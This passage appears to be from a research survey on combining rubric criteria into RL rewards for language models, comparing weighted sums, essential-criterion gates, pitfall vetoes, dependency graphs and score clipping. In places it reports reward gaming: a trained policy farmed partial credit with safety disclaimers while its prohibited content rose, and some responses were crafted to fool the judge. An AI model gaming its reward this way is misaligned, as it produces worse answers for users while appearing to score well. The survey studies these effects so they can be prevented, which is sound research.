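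The exact win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues tested several variants of their precision reward with a second set of instructions. Without any change to the models, one variant's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6% and another's from 14.3% to 65.2%. They did not repeat this test for the standard reward, so its 3.1% win rate may also depend on the instructions, although the growth in length does not.

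### Compensation without a comparison run

Some faults got worse even though the rubrics listed them. In the strong-judge medical run at Scale AI, responses became more likely to include content that a criterion prohibited. The table shows how much each type of criterion contributed to the increase in reward, which is its weight multiplied by the change in the share of those criteria met.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Effect on reward (points) |
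|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Topic mention | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Prohibited content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

The policy lost 0.3 points on prohibited content but gained 2.9 from safety disclaimers alone. The gain more than offset the loss, which an all-or-nothing rule would not have rewarded. Disclaimers provided about a fifth of the total gain with only a twelfth of the weight, which fits partial-credit farming. But specific factual statements provided nearly half of it, so the policy did not improve its score with boilerplate alone.

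We can't tell how much of the decline in quality came from adding up the verdicts without a second run that uses the same prompts, criteria and judge but combines the verdicts differently. The policy may have learned disclaimers first because they are easy, and a strict reward might have produced the same order. Long answers could also come from the choice of criteria, the judge or the training algorithm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made such comparisons and attributed the medical reversal largely to aggregation.

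Ryu and colleagues ran one controlled test of compensation, though between precision and coverage rather than between individual criteria. Training on the plain average of the two gave 55.3% precision and 26.2% coverage, while training on FORK's harmonic mean gave 53.2% precision and 32.5% coverage. The plain average had let the policy make up for low coverage with slightly higher precision.

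## Rewards that combine partial credit with hard requirements

A rubric usually mixes criteria that a response must meet with criteria that are desirable but optional. The half-and-half hybrid and the two-stage schedule described earlier treat both kinds the same, and conjunctive groups are equally strict about every criterion in a group. Several papers from 2026 propose rewards that are stricter about some criteria than others. Most report good results for a whole training method, but few test the strict part separately.

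Suppose a user uploads a chart of a shop's monthly sales and asks which month had the biggest rise. The rubric has six criteria.

| | Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names March | Essential | 3 |
| 2 | Reads the sales figures correctly | Essential | 3 |
| 3 | Gives the size of the rise in the month it names | Minor | 1 |
| 4 | Explains how it compared the months | Minor | 1 |
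| 5 | Rounds figures to the nearest hundred | Minor | 1 |
| 6 | Stays under 50 words | Minor | 1 |

The rubric also lists one pitfall, which is to name December, the month with the highest total sales. Response A meets every criterion. Response B names April but meets the other five criteria. Response C meets the first four criteria but doesn't round its figures and runs over the word limit. None of the three responses names December. The table gives their rewards under the rules discussed below.

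| Reward rule | A (perfect) | B (misses an essential item) | C (misses two minor items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All-or-nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Essential gate | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Pitfall veto, with half the reward for the final answer | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Share of required criteria, all six required | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Share of required criteria, minor ones as a 0.2 bonus | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
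| Prerequisite graph | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Clipped scores, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

### Gates on essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from researchers at Huawei, trains a model to answer questions about images. Programs score the criteria that have an exact answer, and a language model gives the others 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is a weighted sum multiplied by a gate $m$:

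$$R = m \sum_{k} w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

Here $\tilde{s}_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ after an adjustment within the group. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. A response can therefore fall partly short on one essential criterion and keep most of its reward. A second gate sets the reward to 0 for faults like endless repetition or mixed languages.

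Under GRPO, the gate changes the sign of Response C's advantage. In a group of these three responses, the weighted sum gives A, B and C advantages of +1.34, −1.07 and −0.27, so training discourages C. With the gate, the advantages are +0.93, −1.39 and +0.46, so training reinforces C, because C meets every essential criterion and B does not.

Adjusting scores within the group makes the gate less predictable. Some programs give graded scores that bunch together, so a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. The method therefore stretches each criterion's graded scores within the group, leaving yes/no scores unchanged. If every response scores above a set cutoff, the stretched scores run from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a rubric has two essential transcription criteria, and the group's scores on each run from 0.90 to 0.99. A response that scores 0.98 on both gets adjusted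 scores of 0.94. Under the formula, both essential criteria count as only partly met, so the reward is 0. This may be rare, since the rubrics used to train the judge average only 3.2 criteria.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared the method with a reward for the final answer alone. The method's average over 15 benchmarks was higher after training on each dataset, at 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4 and 78.2 against 77.4. The researchers argue that meeting additional criteria shouldn't compensate for failing essential ones, but they don't test whether the gate improves training. The two methods also differ in their rubrics, scoring programs and stretching, and no run removes only the gate.

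### Vetoes for pitfalls

A veto can also apply to errors instead of omissions. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train a smaller image model with rubrics that include pitfalls such as common hallucinations. If the judge confirms that a response fell into one, the response loses all credit for its answer and for the other criteria. Otherwise, leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, its reward is

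$$R = \frac{1}{2} R_{\text{ans}} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and $s_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$. Response B loses the answer half of the reward but keeps 0.35 for the criteria it met. If it had named December instead of April, it would have earned nothing.

The veto doesn't match the labels very well. The instructions to the rubric writer describe a response that violates an essential criterion as "functionally useless", but such a response loses only that criterion's weight, plus the half of the reward for the final answer if that is also wrong. The instructions also give pitfalls a weight of only −1 or −2, while other criteria go up to 5, yet a single pitfall cancels the whole reward. The method therefore penalizes false statements much more heavily than important omissions.

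In principle, this could prevent a problem in the Scale AI medical run, where the policy lost a little reward for prohibited content and gained far more elsewhere. Tian and colleagues don't test this, since both rubric runs in their ablation keep the veto, and they don't report how often it took effect. The answer-only reward averaged 66.25 on four general and academic metrics, and adding the rubric score raised the average to 67.74. Normalizing each criterion separately, and applying its credit only up to the sentence that supports the verdict, gave 68.04. The answer-only run also used larger batches, so the 1.49-point gain from adding rubrics isn't perfectly controlled.

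### Bonuses and penalties

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, divide criteria into required, bonus and penalty criteria. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{req}}$, $\bar{s}_{\text{bonus}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{pen}}$ be the share of each kind that a response meets, where meeting a penalty criterion means avoiding the fault. The reward is

$$R = \bar{s}_{\text{req}} + \alpha\,\bar{s}_{\text{bonus}} - \beta\,(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{pen}})$$

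A bonus is meant to reward an extra without punishing its absence, and a penalty is meant to punish a fault without rewarding its avoidance, but this distinction disappears under GRPO. The penalty term equals $\beta\,\bar{s}_{\text{pen}}$ minus the constant $\beta$, and GRPO cancels constants, so a penalty criterion has the same effect as a bonus criterion with the same coefficient. The formula is a weighted sum with three classes of weight, so meeting some criteria can still compensate for failing others. If the two essential criteria in the sales rubric are required and the four minor ones are bonuses, C beats B as long as $\alpha$ is below 1. When $\alpha$ is above 1, B's extras outweigh C's correct month.

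Mehta and colleagues did not test bonuses or penalties in their instruction-following experiment. They made every criterion required and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0, which gives the unweighted fractional reward. That rule ranks B above C, because B misses only one criterion. They also report training on CoreCraft, a simulated business, but don't compare values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ there either, and they describe this kind of reward shaping as an open question.

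The experiment is still informative about partial credit on long rubrics. Experts wrote 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each (median 19). Before training, Qwen3-4B met 57.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts. If it met each of 19 criteria independently at that rate, only about one response in 32,000 would meet them all, and an all-or-nothing reward would give almost no signal.

After training on about 900 of the prompts, the model met 73.4% of the criteria. Its full-compliance score on AdvancedIF, which it had not trained on, rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. This 8.4-point gain is larger than the 6.7 points that He and colleagues obtained with an all-or-nothing reward, but the models, prompts and rubrics all differ. The result shows that partial credit can raise full compliance on long rubrics. Because it comes from one training run with no stricter reward for comparison, it does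 not show that partial credit works better than a gate.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

B gives the size of April's rise and explains how it compared the months. A judge could mark both criteria as met, though neither deserves much credit when the month is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* handles such cases with GEAR, which records the dependencies between criteria in a graph. The researchers build each rubric's graph before training and use it for every response to that prompt.

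A link in the graph can be a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation link. Under an activation link, one criterion applies only if another holds. For example, a penalty for omitting medical caveats should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of credit that the dependent criterion keeps when the earlier one is unmet. The default factors are 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation links.

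The judge gives each criterion a probability $p_i$ of being met. GEAR works through the graph from the earliest criteria and adjusts each probability:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \bigl( q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \bigr)$$

The reward is then the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities. Suppose that in the sales rubric, criterion 3 depends strongly on criterion 1 and criterion 4 depends on it weakly. B's credit falls from 1 to 0.2 on criterion 3 and from 1 to 0.6 on criterion 4, so its reward is (3 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1 + 1)/10, or 0.58. With retention factors of 1, the reward would be 0.70, the same as under the plain weighted sum, while factors of 0 with yes/no verdicts would create a hard gate and give 0.50.

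Prerequisite links have the greatest advantage over a hard gate when the judge is unsure whether a prerequisite is met. If the judge gives a prerequisite a 40% chance of being met, a hard gate with a 50% cutoff cancels all credit for the criteria that depend on it, while a strong prerequisite link keeps 52% of that credit.

This paper compares hard gating with two softer rules, a plain weighted sum and GEAR. The researchers trained two models with each rule, changing only how the scores were combined, and averaged the results over three seeds.

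| Model | Benchmark | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench-500 | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| | WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| | PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| | Average | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench-500 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| | WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| | PLawBench | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |
| | Average | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

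Hard gating did worse than the weighted sum in all six comparisons, while GEAR did better by 5.5 to 8.4 points. Replacing the weighted sum in RaR with GEAR also raised the average from 59.6 to 65.1 with Qwen and from 60.0 to 66.1 with Llama.

These results suggest that respecting dependencies between criteria is useful, but that a hard cutoff can do more harm than good. They aren't direct evidence against the Huawei gate, which cancels the whole reward when an essential criterion fails, because the gate tested here cancels credit only for criteria that depend on an unmet one. GEAR both uses probabilities and lets criteria keep some credit when a prerequisite is unmet, so the table can't show which of these two changes to the tested gate matters more.

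### Limiting extreme scores

A different way to limit compensation is to restrict how much any one criterion can contribute. Fan and colleagues do this for continuous judge scores with a method called Dual-Center Clipping. For each group, it sorts all the scores on all the criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It chooses the split that minimizes the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. The two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, become the limits for every score $d_{ik}$:

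$$h_{ik} = \min\bigl(c_+, \max(c_-, d_{ik})\bigr)$$

The reward is the weighted or unweighted average of the clipped scores. Suppose the judge gives +10 for each criterion met and −10 for each one missed, but gives C +40 for naming March because it is unusually confident that C does so. C's raw scores average 8.3 and B's average 6.7. Clipping to the range −10 to +10 reduces the +40 to +10 and C's average to 3.3, below B's 6.7.

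B now ranks above C, even though B names the wrong month. This is correct by the paper's standard, because the true ranking depends on how many criteria each response meets. Clipping therefore doesn't impose any hard requirements. It prevents one very confident verdict from outweighing several others, even if that verdict concerns the most important criterion.

The table shows how much this helps in the ranking tests, measured by the percentage of groups in which each type of score ranked every response correctly.

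| Judge | Dataset | Raw | Yes/no | Probability | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.3 | 31.4 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.9 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 17.2 | 36.1 | 42.1 |

Yes/no verdicts did worst everywhere, partly because a tie between two responses of different quality counts as an error. Using probabilities didn't solve the problem, because 57% to 94% of them were above 0.98 or below 0.02, which gives little more information than a yes or no.

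Clipping has an ablation that isolates its effect, unlike the gate and the veto. The 6.4-point advantage over raw scores on WritingBench, mentioned earlier, came from runs that differed only in clipping. In the ranking tests, nearly all the improvement came from the upper limit. Clipping only the high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping both ends. None of the training runs used yes/no verdicts or a gate, so the experiment doesn't compare clipping with a strict reward.

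### Labels, verdicts and ties

To use a gate, someone has to decide which criteria are essential. If the rubric writer mistakenly labeled the word limit essential, the Huawei gate would give C a reward of 0, the same as B. If the writer labeled the correct month additional, B would earn 0.70.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several language models each draft a rubric, and a merging step keeps only the criteria that appear in most drafts. When a trusted reference answer is available, the instructions also require that answer to satisfy every essential criterion. This check can catch a criterion that would wrongly fail a correct answer, but it can't catch an essential criterion that the models mislabeled as additional.

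Giving important criteria more weight avoids the sudden drop to 0, but it isn't reliable either. Fan and colleagues gave hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft criteria a weight of 1, then compared the resulting rankings with a true ranking calculated with the same weights. Compared with equal weights, these weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from labeled data improved accuracy in nine of the ten.

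A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because a wrong rejection can cancel the whole reward and a wrong acceptance can let a bad response through. The trained judge in the Huawei experiments was right on 95.0% of criteria. If its errors are independent and as common on essential criteria as on others, about one in ten responses with two essential criteria will get a wrong verdict on at least one of them.

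Exact checks reduce the second risk. In one test, the question was which part of a power plant makes steam, and the response described "the main heat exchange vessel" without naming the boiler. A language-model judge gave it full credit. When the model only had to extract the answer for a program to check, it found no answer, and the response got 0. On responses written to fool the judge, these programs lowered the rate of undeserved credit only from 21.2% to 18.0%.

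Finally, a gate can bring back tied groups. The table shows the share of groups of eight responses in which all eight fail the gate, using the earlier tie calculation on the essential criteria alone. The calculation assumes that the criteria are independent and ignores partly met criteria.

| Chance of meeting each essential criterion | 1 essential criterion | 2 essential criteria | 4 essential criteria |
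|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 47% | 94% |

A gate on one or two essential criteria removes little of the signal unless the policy is weak, but a gate on four can remove most of it. Groups in which every response passes are less of a problem than under a threshold reward, because the responses can still differ on the additional criteria.

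The way the Huawei researchers filtered their training prompts doesn't prevent these ties. They sampled eight responses per prompt from the starting model and kept the prompts on which at least one response got no credit for an essential criterion, including those on which all eight did. This reduced one dataset from 38,870 prompts to 9,551. GEAR is less likely to produce such ties, because a response that misses an important criterion still earns credit for the criteria that don't depend on it.
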